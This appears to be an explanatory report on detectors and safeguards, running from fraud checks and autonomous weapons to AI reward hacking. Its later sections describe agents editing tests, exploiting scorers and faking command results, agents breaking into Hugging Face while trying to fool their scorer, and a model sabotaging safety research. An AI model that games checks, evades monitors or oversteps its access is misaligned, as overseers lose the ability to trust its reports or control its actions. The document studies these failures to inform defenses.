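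In its first rollout, HMRC asked most families for at least four kinds of evidence, including letters from a school and a doctor, but it now asks for two. The payroll check is better still for employees, because HMRC already has the record and someone living abroad would struggle to fake a British job. It doesn't help the self-employed, who still have to prove where they live.

### What automatic triggers save

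Without triggers, agencies would have to check everyone or accept the losses. HMRC argued that its approach was less burdensome than asking every family to reconfirm its claim regularly, and the first rollout affected only about 0.3% of families. Travel data also identified ineligible people better than HMRC's other child benefit checks. In the pilot, 61% of enquiries found fraud or error, compared with about 50% in the other checks.

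Weak checks have also been expensive for Michigan. Its unemployment agency paid up to $8.5 billion on fraudulent claims during the COVID-19 pandemic, according to the Detroit Free Press article *Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency paid up to $8.5B to fraudulent claims*. That is about 400 times what the agency had refunded to people it wrongly accused of fraud, although refunds don't measure the bankruptcies and distress that the false accusations caused.

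HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million and that the whole scheme will save £366 million over five years. It expected a return of about £14 for every £1 spent, while the British government usually looks for at least £3. The £60 million comes to about £6,300 for each ineligible claim, which is more than two years of benefit for a family with two children. The figure is therefore an estimate of what HMRC would have gone on paying, although some parents might have reported their move in the meantime. HMRC has not yet added the cost of correcting the mistakes.

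Most of that saving could have been made without the harm to eligible families. The 5,327 people whom the payroll check cleared contributed nothing to it. Asking families first would have meant paying about 9,000 ineligible ones for another month. At current rates, that would cost between £1 million and £2 million if they had one or two children each, or about 3% of the saving at most. A bank that sees a thief emptying an account has a much better reason to act before asking, because all the money would be gone a month later.

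## Safeguards and their limits

A bank that calls its customers before blocking a payment will inconvenience fewer honest people, but a thief may use the delay to empty an account. Most safeguards similarly make one kind of failure rarer and another more common, so their value depends on which failure does more harm.

| Safeguard | Misses | Evasion | Collateral matches | Spoofing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
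| Two detectors must agree | More | Easier | Fewer | Harder |
| Either of two detectors is enough | Fewer | Harder | More | Easier |
| "Act on x unless y is near" | More | Easier | Fewer | Little change |
| Limits on time, area and number of actions | More | Easier | Fewer | Less total damage, but decoys can use up the limit |
| Human confirmation | More, especially under time pressure | Little change | Fewer, if the human knows more than the machine | Harder, on the same condition |
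| Notice and appeal | Slightly more | Easier | Less harm from each | Less harm from each |

### A second detector

The detector with a 99% true-positive rate and a 1% false-positive rate had a precision of only 9% when one input in 1,000 was a target, with 99 correct matches and 999 false ones per 100,000 inputs. Now add a second detector that is just as good, and let the system act only when both report a match. If their errors are independent, the rates multiply:

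> detection rate = 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 98%
>
> false-positive rate = 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01%

The pair produces 98 correct matches and 10 false ones, which raises precision to 91%, but it misses about one more target.

The gain depends heavily on the errors being independent. Two cameras may both fail in fog, and two classifiers may have learned the same shortcut from the same training data. The next table assumes that some of each detector's false positives come from look-alikes that always trigger both detectors, and that all other errors are independent.

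| Share of false positives that look-alikes cause | False matches by the pair | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 91% |
| 10% | 108 | 48% |
| 50% | 502 | 16% |
| All | 999 | 9% |

When a system acts only if two detectors both trigger, a small overlap in their false positives is enough to remove much of the benefit of the second detector. The pair's false-positive rate is the first detector's rate multiplied by the chance that the second also gives a false positive on the same input. Testing each detector separately doesn't reveal that chance, so a buyer needs a test of both on the same inputs.

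The USS Gettysburg's two systems for recognising friendly aircraft, IFF and the Link 16 data network, were both unreliable on the night it fired on its own side's jets. On the British Tornado, a single power failure could have disabled both IFF modes. HMRC's payroll check worked better as a second detector because its errors had different causes from those in the flight records. If a family came home by ferry, the flight records would suggest they were still abroad, but payroll records would show that a British employer was still paying a parent.

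When a system acts only if two detectors agree, a spoofer has to fool both, but an evader has to defeat only one. For example, a decoy transmitter is unlikely to fool a missile that requires both a radar signal and the shape of a radar vehicle, but the vehicle's crew can defeat the missile by hiding either one.

A system that acts when either detector reports a match reverses these effects. If the detectors' errors are independent, it catches 99.99% of targets, but its precision falls to about 5%. That might suit a first screening that leads only to a closer look. Adding a third detector and acting when at least two report a match improves both detection and precision over a single detector. With independent errors, this system would catch 99.97% of targets with a precision of 77%. Errors with shared causes would also reduce this gain.

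### Exclusion rules

A designer can add a condition that stops the system from acting, instead of requiring more evidence of a target. The Article 36 paper by Moyes gives the general form as "x, unless the proximity of y or z". Participants in arms-control talks have suggested such rules several times to protect civilians. A common example is a weapon that deactivates when it detects an ambulance in its target zone.

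Moyes objects that exclusion rules reverse the burden of proof. International law presumes that a person or object is civilian unless there is evidence to the contrary. A machine with an exclusion rule withholds fire only from things it can recognise as protected, so civilians have to identify themselves. A rule that exempts ambulances, for example, would not protect a family in an unmarked car.

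He also warns that such rules could endanger the status of the red cross and red crescent once people know that the emblems can stop certain weapons from striking. A fighter who painted a red cross on an ammunition truck would evade the weapon, and as more fighters did so, the emblem would become weaker evidence of an ambulance. The other side would then have a reason to drop the rule, which would leave real ambulances less safe.

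An exclusion profile has its own misses and collateral matches. Many kinds of vehicle serve as ambulances, and their markings may be hard to see in dust or at night, so the weapon may still strike one. The weapon may also hold fire because something near a real target resembles a protected object. A commander has to understand how both profiles will work together, and Moyes argues that anything beyond a very simple combination soon becomes as unpredictable as a profile that changes during use.

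IFF is an exclusion rule of this kind when a crew treats an aircraft as hostile unless it sends the right code. Encryption makes the code much harder to copy than a painted emblem. But the aircraft still has to transmit the code, and the Tornado's crew died after its transponder failed to do so. Civilians cannot carry a secret code that every army's weapons would accept, and if they could, fighters would try to obtain it.

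Moyes's most practical concern is that commanders may use a weapon more widely because they think an exclusion rule makes it safer. Suppose 10% of a weapon's strikes hit protected vehicles, and an exclusion rule prevents four-fifths of those errors. In 100 strikes, the weapon would hit 2 protected vehicles instead of 10. If commanders then approved 600 strikes, it would hit 12. Moyes therefore suggests that commanders estimate civilian harm as if the exclusion rule did not work.

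He considers some exclusion rules manageable, such as one that makes a ship's missile defence stop firing when an aircraft is about to cross its line of fire. The setting is fairly controlled, and an aircraft can appear on the radar in only a limited number of ways. But he adds that the rule should not be an excuse to leave the system running all the time or supervise it less.

### Limits on time, area and number of actions

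A user who cannot improve a system's target profile can still limit what the system encounters, for example by limiting how long it stays active. Eight farmers in Cambodia died when their truck hit two old anti-vehicle mines. Mines that switched themselves off after a few months could not have killed them. The profile would have been just as crude, but the mines would have switched off before the conditions their users had in mind could change.

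The Article 36 paper supports limiting area and duration because a commander has less detailed information about a larger area, and the information becomes less reliable over time. Moyes quotes the Red Cross as telling the 2019 arms talks that planning assumptions must remain valid until the strike.

Limiting where or when a system operates improves precision only if the user chooses a place or time with a higher share of intended targets, such as a stretch of desert without civilian traffic. If civilian and military vehicles are evenly mixed, halving the area halves the number of each, and a match is just as likely to be wrong as before.

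Users can also keep things other than the target out of the area. One rule in the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) allows armies to use certain landmines only in marked areas that soldiers monitor and that have fences or other barriers to keep civilians out. In 2006, 25 countries endorsed a similar approach to anti-vehicle mines. Moyes notes that the mines keep working after a fence decays or the soldiers flee, and that civilians bear the burden of staying away.

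The number of actions matters because errors accumulate. If each strike has a 95% chance of hitting an intended target and errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong strike is:

> 1 − 0.95^n

If each strike has a 5% chance of hitting the wrong thing and errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is 40% over ten strikes and 92% over 50. If errors share a cause, they tend to come together, so an operation may go perfectly or hit the wrong thing many times in a row. A limit on the number of strikes then matters even more, because it gives people a chance to notice the pattern.

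HMRC could have used such a limit in its first child benefit rollout. If it had started with 50 enquiries a week, as it did when it resumed the scheme, and needed a month to hear back from families, it might have noticed the problem after about 200 enquiries. But at that rate, all 23,794 enquiries would have taken about nine years, and many ineligible families would have kept receiving money in the meantime. A temporary limit avoids most of this delay if the agency raises it once a random check shows that the matches are accurate.

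People can evade a time limit by waiting, as a radar crew might do if it knows how long a loitering weapon can stay in the air. A limit on the number of strikes gives an opponent a reason to use decoys, since ten cheap decoys could use up every strike of a weapon allowed only ten, leaving none for real targets.

### Asking a human to confirm

A human reviewer is another kind of second detector, and can look beyond the sensor data, for example by phoning a customer or asking whether a friendly aircraft is due back. A reviewer without the time or means to do that only re-examines the data the machine has already classified.

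Reviewers also tend to trust the machine too much, which psychologists call *automation bias*. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) asked students to monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Some had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, the students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. Some also followed the aid's wrong advice when instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted it.

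People's tendency to trust automated systems too readily varies with experience. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports an identification experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, while those with a little more knowledge trusted it too readily. The bias levelled off among those who knew most. A short course on a new system could therefore make operators more confident in it without making them better at spotting its mistakes.

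A review is much less useful when the reviewer defers to the machine. If a reviewer checks the single detector's 99 correct and 999 false matches, and accepts 95% of the correct ones and 10% of the false ones, precision rises from 9% to 48%. If the same reviewer accepts half of all matches without checking them and judges the rest as before, precision rises only to 15%.

Time is often the tightest constraint. Checking those 1,098 matches would take about 91 hours at five minutes each, or about six hours at 20 seconds each. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* on Lavender, an Israeli system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. One intelligence officer described spending about 20 seconds on each person before approving a bombing, mainly to check that the target was male. Abraham's sources said that the army knew about 10% of the markings were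 wrong. The army denied using an AI system to identify militants and said that analysts had to examine each target independently.

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide, which left little chance to get information the computer lacked. Longer reviews can also fail when the reviewer has no additional information. The Google reviewer who saw a father's medical photos of his son had no more information about why he had taken them than the classifier did. The human review proposed in Michigan would have made it easier to accept the computer's decision than to correct it, because reviewers would have needed a manager's approval only for corrections.

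Human oversight also depends on what the system does when the operator does nothing. If it needs approval to act, a distracted operator causes a miss, but if it acts unless somebody stops it, the distraction can let it act on something that matches the signature but isn't the target. According to the ICRC, almost all autonomous weapons now in use have an operator who supervises them and can intervene. The intervention still has to come in time, and the order to cease fire reached the Gettysburg well after its second missile.

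Human reviewers who see only the inputs that matched the profile can't catch targets that didn't match, including those that evaded it deliberately. Staff can catch some of these targets by also checking a random sample of the inputs that did not match.

### Reversal, notice and appeal

Some safeguards are meant to limit the harm from wrong matches. A mail filter can move a message to a spam folder instead of deleting it, and an agency can ask a family for evidence before stopping its benefits. Nobody can undo a missile strike, so weapons depend much more on getting the match right beforehand.

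An action that people can easily undo has a lower cost of false matches, *F*, in the cutoff rule. In the earlier bank example, a wrongly blocked payment did £20 of harm and the cutoff was a 9% chance of fraud. If customers can unblock a payment at once and the harm falls to £2, the cutoff drops to 1%. The bank would then block more honest payments, although each block would do less harm. If unblocking later became slow, the low cutoff would do far more damage than the bank had planned for.

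Advance notice lets innocent people explain themselves before they lose anything, but it also gives the guilty time to act. This is a bigger problem when they can use that time to move their cash than when they can only collect another month of child benefit.

An appeal helps only the people who make one. Suppose an agency wrongly suspends 100 people. Each loses £2,000 if the mistake is never corrected, or £200 if a successful appeal corrects it. Without appeals, they lose £200,000 in total. If ten people appeal and win, the total falls by only 9%, to £182,000. If 80 do, it falls by 72%, to £56,000. In Michigan, only about 7% of the fraud cases had gone through an appeal before the final review.

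An appeal also needs a reviewer with new information and no stake in the result. YouTube, however, sends a Content ID dispute to the claimant first. Even a successful appeal usually corrects only one case. Checking a random sample of all matches would help an agency correct the profile.

### When a weapon's user must verify the target

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that its target is a military objective. An operator who fires a missile at a particular radar can do this before launch, but it is less clear how to do it for a weapon that will search an area and select a target from whatever matches its profile.

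Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argues that the user of such a weapon cannot complete the duty when activating it. He points out that military doctrine treats target selection as a series of steps that narrow a pool of candidates. Humans still do some of the narrowing when they choose the category of target, and the machine does the rest when it finds a member of that category.

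Sari divides verification into four elements: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether the target is legally a military objective, and identifying the particular person or object targeted. The last cannot happen at launch because nobody yet knows what the weapon will find. In his view, the duty to verify applies to the actual person or object the weapon selects, and it continues until the weapon or its operator has identified that target.

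His conclusion also affects proportionality, the rule against attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with their military advantage. Somebody must verify that there is a military objective before weighing the two. If verification is incomplete when the weapon launches, the user cannot have completed the proportionality assessment either.

The ICRC also starts from the fact that users do not know exactly what will be struck, but concludes that they must assess every possible strike in advance, whatever might trigger it. This assessment must cover the whole area and period in which the weapon is active and allow for changes that users can reasonably foresee. Humans, not machines, must make these legal judgements. The ICRC accepts that such an assessment is possible only under strict limits, because otherwise there would be too many possible strikes to consider.

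A drone that hunts radars shows where the two views differ. If its user knows that every matching radar in a small area belongs to an enemy missile battery, the user can judge all the possible strikes beforehand. Sari's remaining step is then little more than confirming that the drone has found one of them. If the area also contains a radar that civilian air traffic controllers use, the user cannot approve every possible strike and, on the ICRC's view, must not launch the drone. On Sari's view, a person or machine still has to verify the radar that the drone finds. An operator with a working data link could do this. Without the link, part of the task would fall to the machine, and the ICRC rules out leaving legal judgements to machines.

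The ICRC's rule is easier to apply because it specifies what a commander must settle before launch. But it depends on the accuracy of the commander's forecast, and a civilian truck can enter the area an hour later. Sari takes that problem seriously, but his account leaves a harder practical question about what a machine can verify. He notes that a 2021 study by the peace research institute SIPRI left open how far in advance a legal assessment may be made and how long it remains valid.

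The Tornado case supports parts of both accounts. A better assessment before deployment could have narrowed the Patriot's profile by removing threats that Iraq did not have, as the ICRC's approach would encourage. But an anti-radiation missile was a lawful target. The error was in classifying the aircraft as one, and approving that category of target could not establish whether the aircraft belonged to it.

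Critics of autonomous weapons also argue about *distinction*, the rule that attackers must tell military targets from civilian ones. The philosopher Nathan Wood disputed some of their claims in 2025. Machines can make the distinction in some cases, since few civilian objects have the flight path of a ballistic missile. The ICRC reports that armies mostly use autonomous weapons against things that are military by nature, such as missiles, radars and warships, and usually where there are no civilians.

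The critics' case is stronger when the target is a person, or an ordinary object that soldiers are using, because a sensor may not show who is surrendering or who is driving a truck. Even then, compliance depends on the setting as well as the weapon.

### The UN talks

The ICRC wants a treaty banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand or predict. For other autonomous weapons, the treaty would limit the targets and the area, duration and scale of use, require effective human supervision, and allow use only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. The advocacy group Article 36 proposed a similar structure in 2019, including a ban on target profiles that change while the weapon is in use.

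Governments have discussed AI weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) for more than a decade. Its 128 member countries decide by consensus, so any of them can block an agreement. A group of government experts adopted its final report in September 2026, according to a UN transcript. In October, seven countries proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft treaty text in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was due to chair the relevant committee, then suggested 15 days in each of the next two years, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026).

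The member countries met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November but did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty. They told the expert group to "elaborate" an international instrument during 2027 and 2028, and put off deciding whether it would be binding. About 100 countries had wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026).

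Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that, among the opponents, the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. Most participating governments replied that the laws of war were not designed for automated targeting. Russia's objections to the rules of procedure also forced the organisers to cancel some formal meetings.

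Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the outcome of the UN talks a significant step forward. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, described the outcome as a glass half full or half empty.

The expert group had worked for three years under an earlier mandate, and the new one allows it to begin drafting an instrument. But the consensus rule still applies, so the countries that blocked a binding mandate in 2026 can also block a binding text in 2028. Some observers and former military officers therefore want governments to consider negotiating outside the CCW. Supporters could then agree on rules without Russia or the United States, but those rules would not bind countries that stayed out.

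## AI agents trained or judged by a signal of success

Weapons, filters and fraud systems use a detector to decide what to act on, while developers of AI agents also use one to decide whether an agent's work has succeeded. They cannot read millions of attempts, so they choose a signature of success. For programming tasks, this is often a set of *unit tests*, short programs that run the new code and check its output. For written answers, it is often the approval of a human rater or of a *reward model*, a second AI model trained to predict what raters will approve. The target is working code or a good answer, and the profile is code that passes every test or an answer that gets a high rating.

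These detectors make ordinary errors. A test may reject a correct program for writing dates in an unexpected format (a miss), or accept a faulty program because the test never tries the input that breaks it (a collateral match). Training adds a further problem, because the system being tested searches for whatever passes. *Reward hacking* happens when an AI system earns a high score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. An agent might exploit a gap in the tests, find an answer that its developers meant to hide, or change the scoring program.

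### How training multiplies a false match

Most AI agents learn partly through *reinforcement learning*, which works roughly as follows:

1. The model makes many attempts at a task, with some randomness so that they differ.
2. The detector scores each attempt, for example 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.
3. The training software adjusts the model so that whatever it did in the high-scoring attempts becomes more likely.
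4. The adjusted model tries again.

The third step uses only the score, so it reinforces an attempt that passes by an exploit as much as one that solves the task. Suppose 50% of attempts solve a task and another 1% pass by exploiting the tests. By the earlier precision formula, with real solutions as the target, about 98% of passes are real. If real solutions are rarer, as on a harder task that only 0.1% of attempts solve, and 1% still exploit the tests, about 9% of passes are real.

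Training on the harder task therefore mostly rewards the exploit. As a simple model, suppose each round doubles the weight of every kind of attempt that passes:

| Rounds of training | Solve the task | Exploit the tests | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 1% | 98.9% |
| 5 | 2.4% | 24% | 74% |
| 10 | 8.4% | 84% | 8% |
| 15 | 9.1% | 91% | 0.3% |

The pass rate rises from 1.1% to 99.7%, which on its own would suggest that the training had gone very well. Precision stays at 9% in every row, but exploits rise from 1% of attempts to about 90%. On the easier task, the same rule leaves exploits at about 2% of attempts. Real training is messier, since a model may learn an exploit faster or slower than a solution.

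Some methods give rare passes extra weight. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a widely used one, which weights each attempt by how many standard deviations its reward lies above the average for a group of attempts at the same task. In a group of 100 attempts, each pass counts for about 1 if 51 pass, but about 10 if only one does. The extra weight helps when the rare pass is a breakthrough, but a rare exploit gets it too.

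Developers can drop tasks that almost no attempt passes, but they would lose some of the tasks a model could learn most from. Impossible tasks are worse than very hard ones, because every pass on them is a false positive.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law goes back to 1975, when the economist Charles Goodhart remarked that statistical regularities in monetary policy tend to break down once a government relies on them for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguished four ways in which a measure can fail once people aim at it:

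| Variant | Why the measure fails | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | A high score reflects luck or error as well as quality | A program passes because the tests happen to skip its bug |
| Extremal | The measure tracks the goal in ordinary cases but not in extreme ones | Raters like fuller answers, so a model pads its answers until they are useless |
| Causal | Changing the measure does not change the thing it measures | An agent edits the tests, and they pass, but the code is still broken |
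| Adversarial | Someone with a different aim takes advantage of the measure | Bank customers keep their cash deposits just under $10,000 |

The regressional variant needs no gaming at all. If a score is the sum of quality and unrelated noise, both normally distributed, then something that scores *s* points above average has an expected quality advantage of:

> s × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

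If the two variances are equal, a program that scores 10 points above average is on average only 5 points better, but picking the highest score still picks better programs. In the other variants, a program with a higher score may be no better, or even worse.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured such a decline in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using language models that are small by today's standards. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of human judgement. They trained smaller reward models on its ratings, optimised a language model against one of these, and used the large reward model to check whether the answers had really improved.

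They described the results in terms of a distance, *d*, which measures how far the language model's outputs have moved from where they started. (It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare two probability distributions.) One way to optimise is to have the model write *n* answers and keep the one that the small reward model scores highest. The other is reinforcement learning. The gain in true score followed two simple curves:

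> keeping the best of n answers: d × (α − β × d)
>
> reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d)

Here α and β are constants that depend mainly on the small reward model. The first curve peaks at d = α / 2β, and at twice that distance the gain has fallen to zero. The small reward model's own score keeps rising well past the peak, so a developer who watched only that score would not know when to stop. Larger reward models and more rating data delayed the decline. A common precaution is to penalize the model for moving away from the original model. In these experiments, the penalty worked much like stopping early and did not produce better answers at a given distance.

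The experiment could not show where human raters go wrong, but *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) examined this. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made the models no better at answering questions about long texts or writing programs, but people who had only a few minutes to check the work were more easily persuaded that it was correct. The evaluators' false-positive rate, the share of incorrect work they accepted as correct, rose by 24% on the questions and 18% on the programs.

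A reward model can also pick up an unintended preference. According to *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a report by MIRI, a research institute that warns about AI risk, one of OpenAI's reward models gave higher scores to text that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models trained with it learned to mention them. OpenAI then used some of their outputs to train new models, and several ended up fixated on the subject. People noticed because goblins are conspicuous, but a slight preference for confident wording could go unnoticed for much longer.

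### What evaluators found in 2025

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's o3 on a range of software and research tasks before its release. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that o3 hacked its reward in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, one set of tasks. Hacking was more than 43 times as common on another set, RE-Bench, which works out to over 30% of runs. On one task, o3 eventually hacked its reward in every run. METR suggests that the rate was higher on RE-Bench because agents could see the whole scoring program, though the tasks may also have been harder. Harder tasks would be expected to produce more exploits because genuine successes on them are rarer.

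METR probably missed some cases. It looked for them by inspecting unusually high scores and by having another AI model read the transcripts. When it compared the two methods on an older model's runs, both found the same two cases, the AI reader found two more, and inspecting the scores found one more, for a total of five. If the methods' errors were independent, the usual estimate of the true total would be 3 × 4 / 2 = 6, so only one case would have been missed. But if both methods tend to miss the same subtle hacks, the true number could be much higher. The estimate also rests on very few cases.

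Misunderstanding does not easily explain o3's behaviour. In one case, METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, though, o3 consistently answered that it had done what the user wanted.

Instructions made little difference. METR ran one task 20 times with each of several prompts. According to MIRI, o3 planned a hack in 80% of runs (16 of 20) with the original prompt and in 95% (19 of 20) when the prompt asked it to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended. The increase may be due to chance, but the request did not solve the problem. When the prompt presented the work as helping scientists, with real consequences, o3 still planned a hack in 14 of 20 runs. METR acknowledges that the scenario was contrived enough that o3 may have recognised it as a test.

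*Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, a one-week student project, also found that o3 still hacked all ten runs when given clearer instructions. An instruction with more detail about the situation reduced this to three in ten. Wording can matter, but it is difficult to predict which wording will help.

METR also paid human programmers for high scores on its tasks, and knows of only one who cheated the way o3 did. The programmers had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and occasionally used them.

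### Tests that no honest program can pass

Evaluators usually have trouble deciding whether a pass was legitimate. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoided this problem by making honest success impossible. It took existing programming tasks and changed the tests so that they contradicted the written instructions. In one version, one test expected a wrong answer. In another, two tests required different results from the same input. The prompt told the model to follow the written instructions if they conflicted with the tests, so every pass was a false match.

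OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the realistic software tasks in which one test was wrong, and 54% of those with contradictory tests. It passed only 2.9% of shorter, self-contained puzzles with one wrong test. To pass, models changed tests they had been told to leave alone, or wrote code that treated the tested inputs differently from all others. Newer Claude models cheated less than an older one, while OpenAI's models improved less.

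These percentages do not mean that GPT-5 cheated on 76% of ordinary work. An agent that faces a solvable task has less reason to cheat, and the benchmark contains only unsolvable ones. It is better suited to comparing precautions, of which Zhong and colleagues tried several:

| Precaution | Effect on cheating | Drawback or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Strict prompt that says to stop if a test is wrong | GPT-5 fell from 92% to 1% on puzzles with contradictory tests | On the software tasks it fell only from 66% to 54% |
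| Hidden tests | Fell to nearly zero | Agents solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks |
| Tests that agents can read but not change | Fell, most clearly for models that mainly edited tests | Agents could still write code to suit particular tests |
| An option to stop and ask for a human | GPT-5 fell from 54% to 9%, and o3 from 49% to 12% | Much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1 |

The option to stop gives the agent an acceptable way to report that a task cannot be done, without changing the tests. Without this option, the agent had to keep submitting code until it passed or ran out of turns. If the only scores are "pass" and "fail", an honest report gets the same zero as a failed attempt.

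### When a model learns to hack during training

Reward hacking on a programming exercise does little harm by itself. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic studied whether it could lead to something worse. They gave a model documents that described ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic's training programme that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. The model learned the exploits, as they expected.

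At about the same point in training, the model began to behave badly on tests unrelated to passing programming exercises. When the researchers asked it to work on the code for a study of reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the project 12% of the time. A detector it helped build was only 65% as effective as one from a normal model. When simply asked about its goals, it reasoned in half of its responses about how to appear better behaved than it was.

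Ordinary safety training with chat conversations made the model behave well in chats but not in agent tasks. Changing the training prompt worked better. When the prompt said that exploiting the tests was acceptable in this setting, the model still hacked more than 99% of the time, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. One explanation is that a model that cheats against instructions learns a general disregard for what people want, while one that has permission does not. The experiment shows that a bad detector can cause damage well beyond the tasks it scores, but not how often this happens in normal training, because the experiment started with documents about cheating.

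Later models still do this. Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery* describes two cases from a 2026 METR study. An Anthropic agent used a loophole despite instructions not to cheat or use workarounds. An internal OpenAI model ignored an instruction to use particular software, then inserted code to erase evidence of how it had reached its result.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In the test, ExploitGym, each agent must use a specified flaw to get into a piece of software, then prove it succeeded by submitting a *flag*, a string of data kept inside. For many of the tasks, the flaw could not be used this way, though the test's developers had not intended that.

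OpenAI let two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examine the agents' messages and reasoning. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) adds that 93% of the tasks they discussed were among the hardest 22%.

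Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without breaking into the software. OpenAI's scorer would have accepted it, but the agents had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would also check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained improperly. They spent much of the next few days trying to find out how the scorer worked and how to make a false success look real. Some ended their own runs, giving up their chance of passing, to provide information for the others.

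About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which grew out of this search. The investigators had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. About 60 seemed to be trying mainly to understand or reach the scorer, and about 30 to find solutions or records of other agents' work. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these labels carefully, and they say the two aims were often hard to separate. Many agents also had no clear idea how the attack would help.

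The agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it considered this manipulation. Such objections rarely changed what the agents did. One agent's stated reasons for continuing were "task impossible, peers doing it". The investigators found no agent that tried to alert a human.

Agents faked command results in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts. The fakes that the investigators noticed were all small trials, but they matter because people and monitoring software rely on transcripts to learn what an agent has done. The agents' reasoning suggests that they meant to deceive the automated scorer, and only rarely a human.

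OpenAI says that the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that it did not intend to release. In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) attributes about 5% of the activity to another model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The attack is therefore weak evidence of how often released models would behave this way. It also took place during an evaluation, so the agents were not being trained on their scores at the time. They had presumably learned to work towards a score in earlier training. OpenAI says that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May.

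A stricter scorer would have made the known flags useless, but the agents already believed the scorer was strict, and that belief drove their research. A check on how an agent got its answer needs to be out of the agent's reach, or it becomes one more thing to attack. Removing the impossible tasks, or giving credit for reporting them, would have taken away much of the reason to attack it.

### The diamond and the camera

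An AI's goal can be about the world or about a sensor reading. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the difference with an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. People watch through a camera and reward the AI if the diamond still appears to be there. The AI could earn the reward by stopping thieves, or by letting a thief take the diamond and putting a picture of it in front of the camera.

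An AI trained on camera footage to guard a diamond could learn to keep the diamond in the vault or to keep a diamond on the screen. Both goals lead to the same actions as long as tampering with the camera is impossible or hasn't occurred to the AI. Training that depends only on the footage cannot reveal which goal the AI has learned. Extra cameras make tampering harder, but the second goal then becomes keeping a diamond on every screen.

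The AI itself may have worked out where the diamond is, in order to plan its actions. Christiano and colleagues therefore ask whether people could train it to report what it has worked out. They would ask questions about cases where they already know the answer, and reward correct replies. Unfortunately, two kinds of reporter would do equally well:

- One gives the answer that follows from the AI's own knowledge of the vault.
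- The other predicts what a person would conclude after watching the footage, and gives that answer.

The replies differ only when the footage would fool a person. People cannot label those cases correctly, so they cannot use them for training. The report describes a series of training methods that might favour the honest reporter, and a way each could fail. Most of these failures are hypothetical, so a method may still work in practice.

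*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) presents four text datasets in which each example has several measurements of whether an event took place. In the difficult examples, the measurements can all be positive either because the event happened or because something tampered with them. A detector has to tell these cases apart without correct labels for the difficult examples. The paper's methods beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but leave considerable room for improvement. Real detectors may lack some of the help provided here, such as a set of easier examples whose measurements are known to be sound.

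### A correct reward and the wrong goal

An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a reward that is always right. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated it with CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The agent received a reward only when it got the coin, which was always at the far right of the level in training.

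When the researchers then moved the coin to other places, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. It had learned to go right, which had earned as much reward during training as going for the coin.

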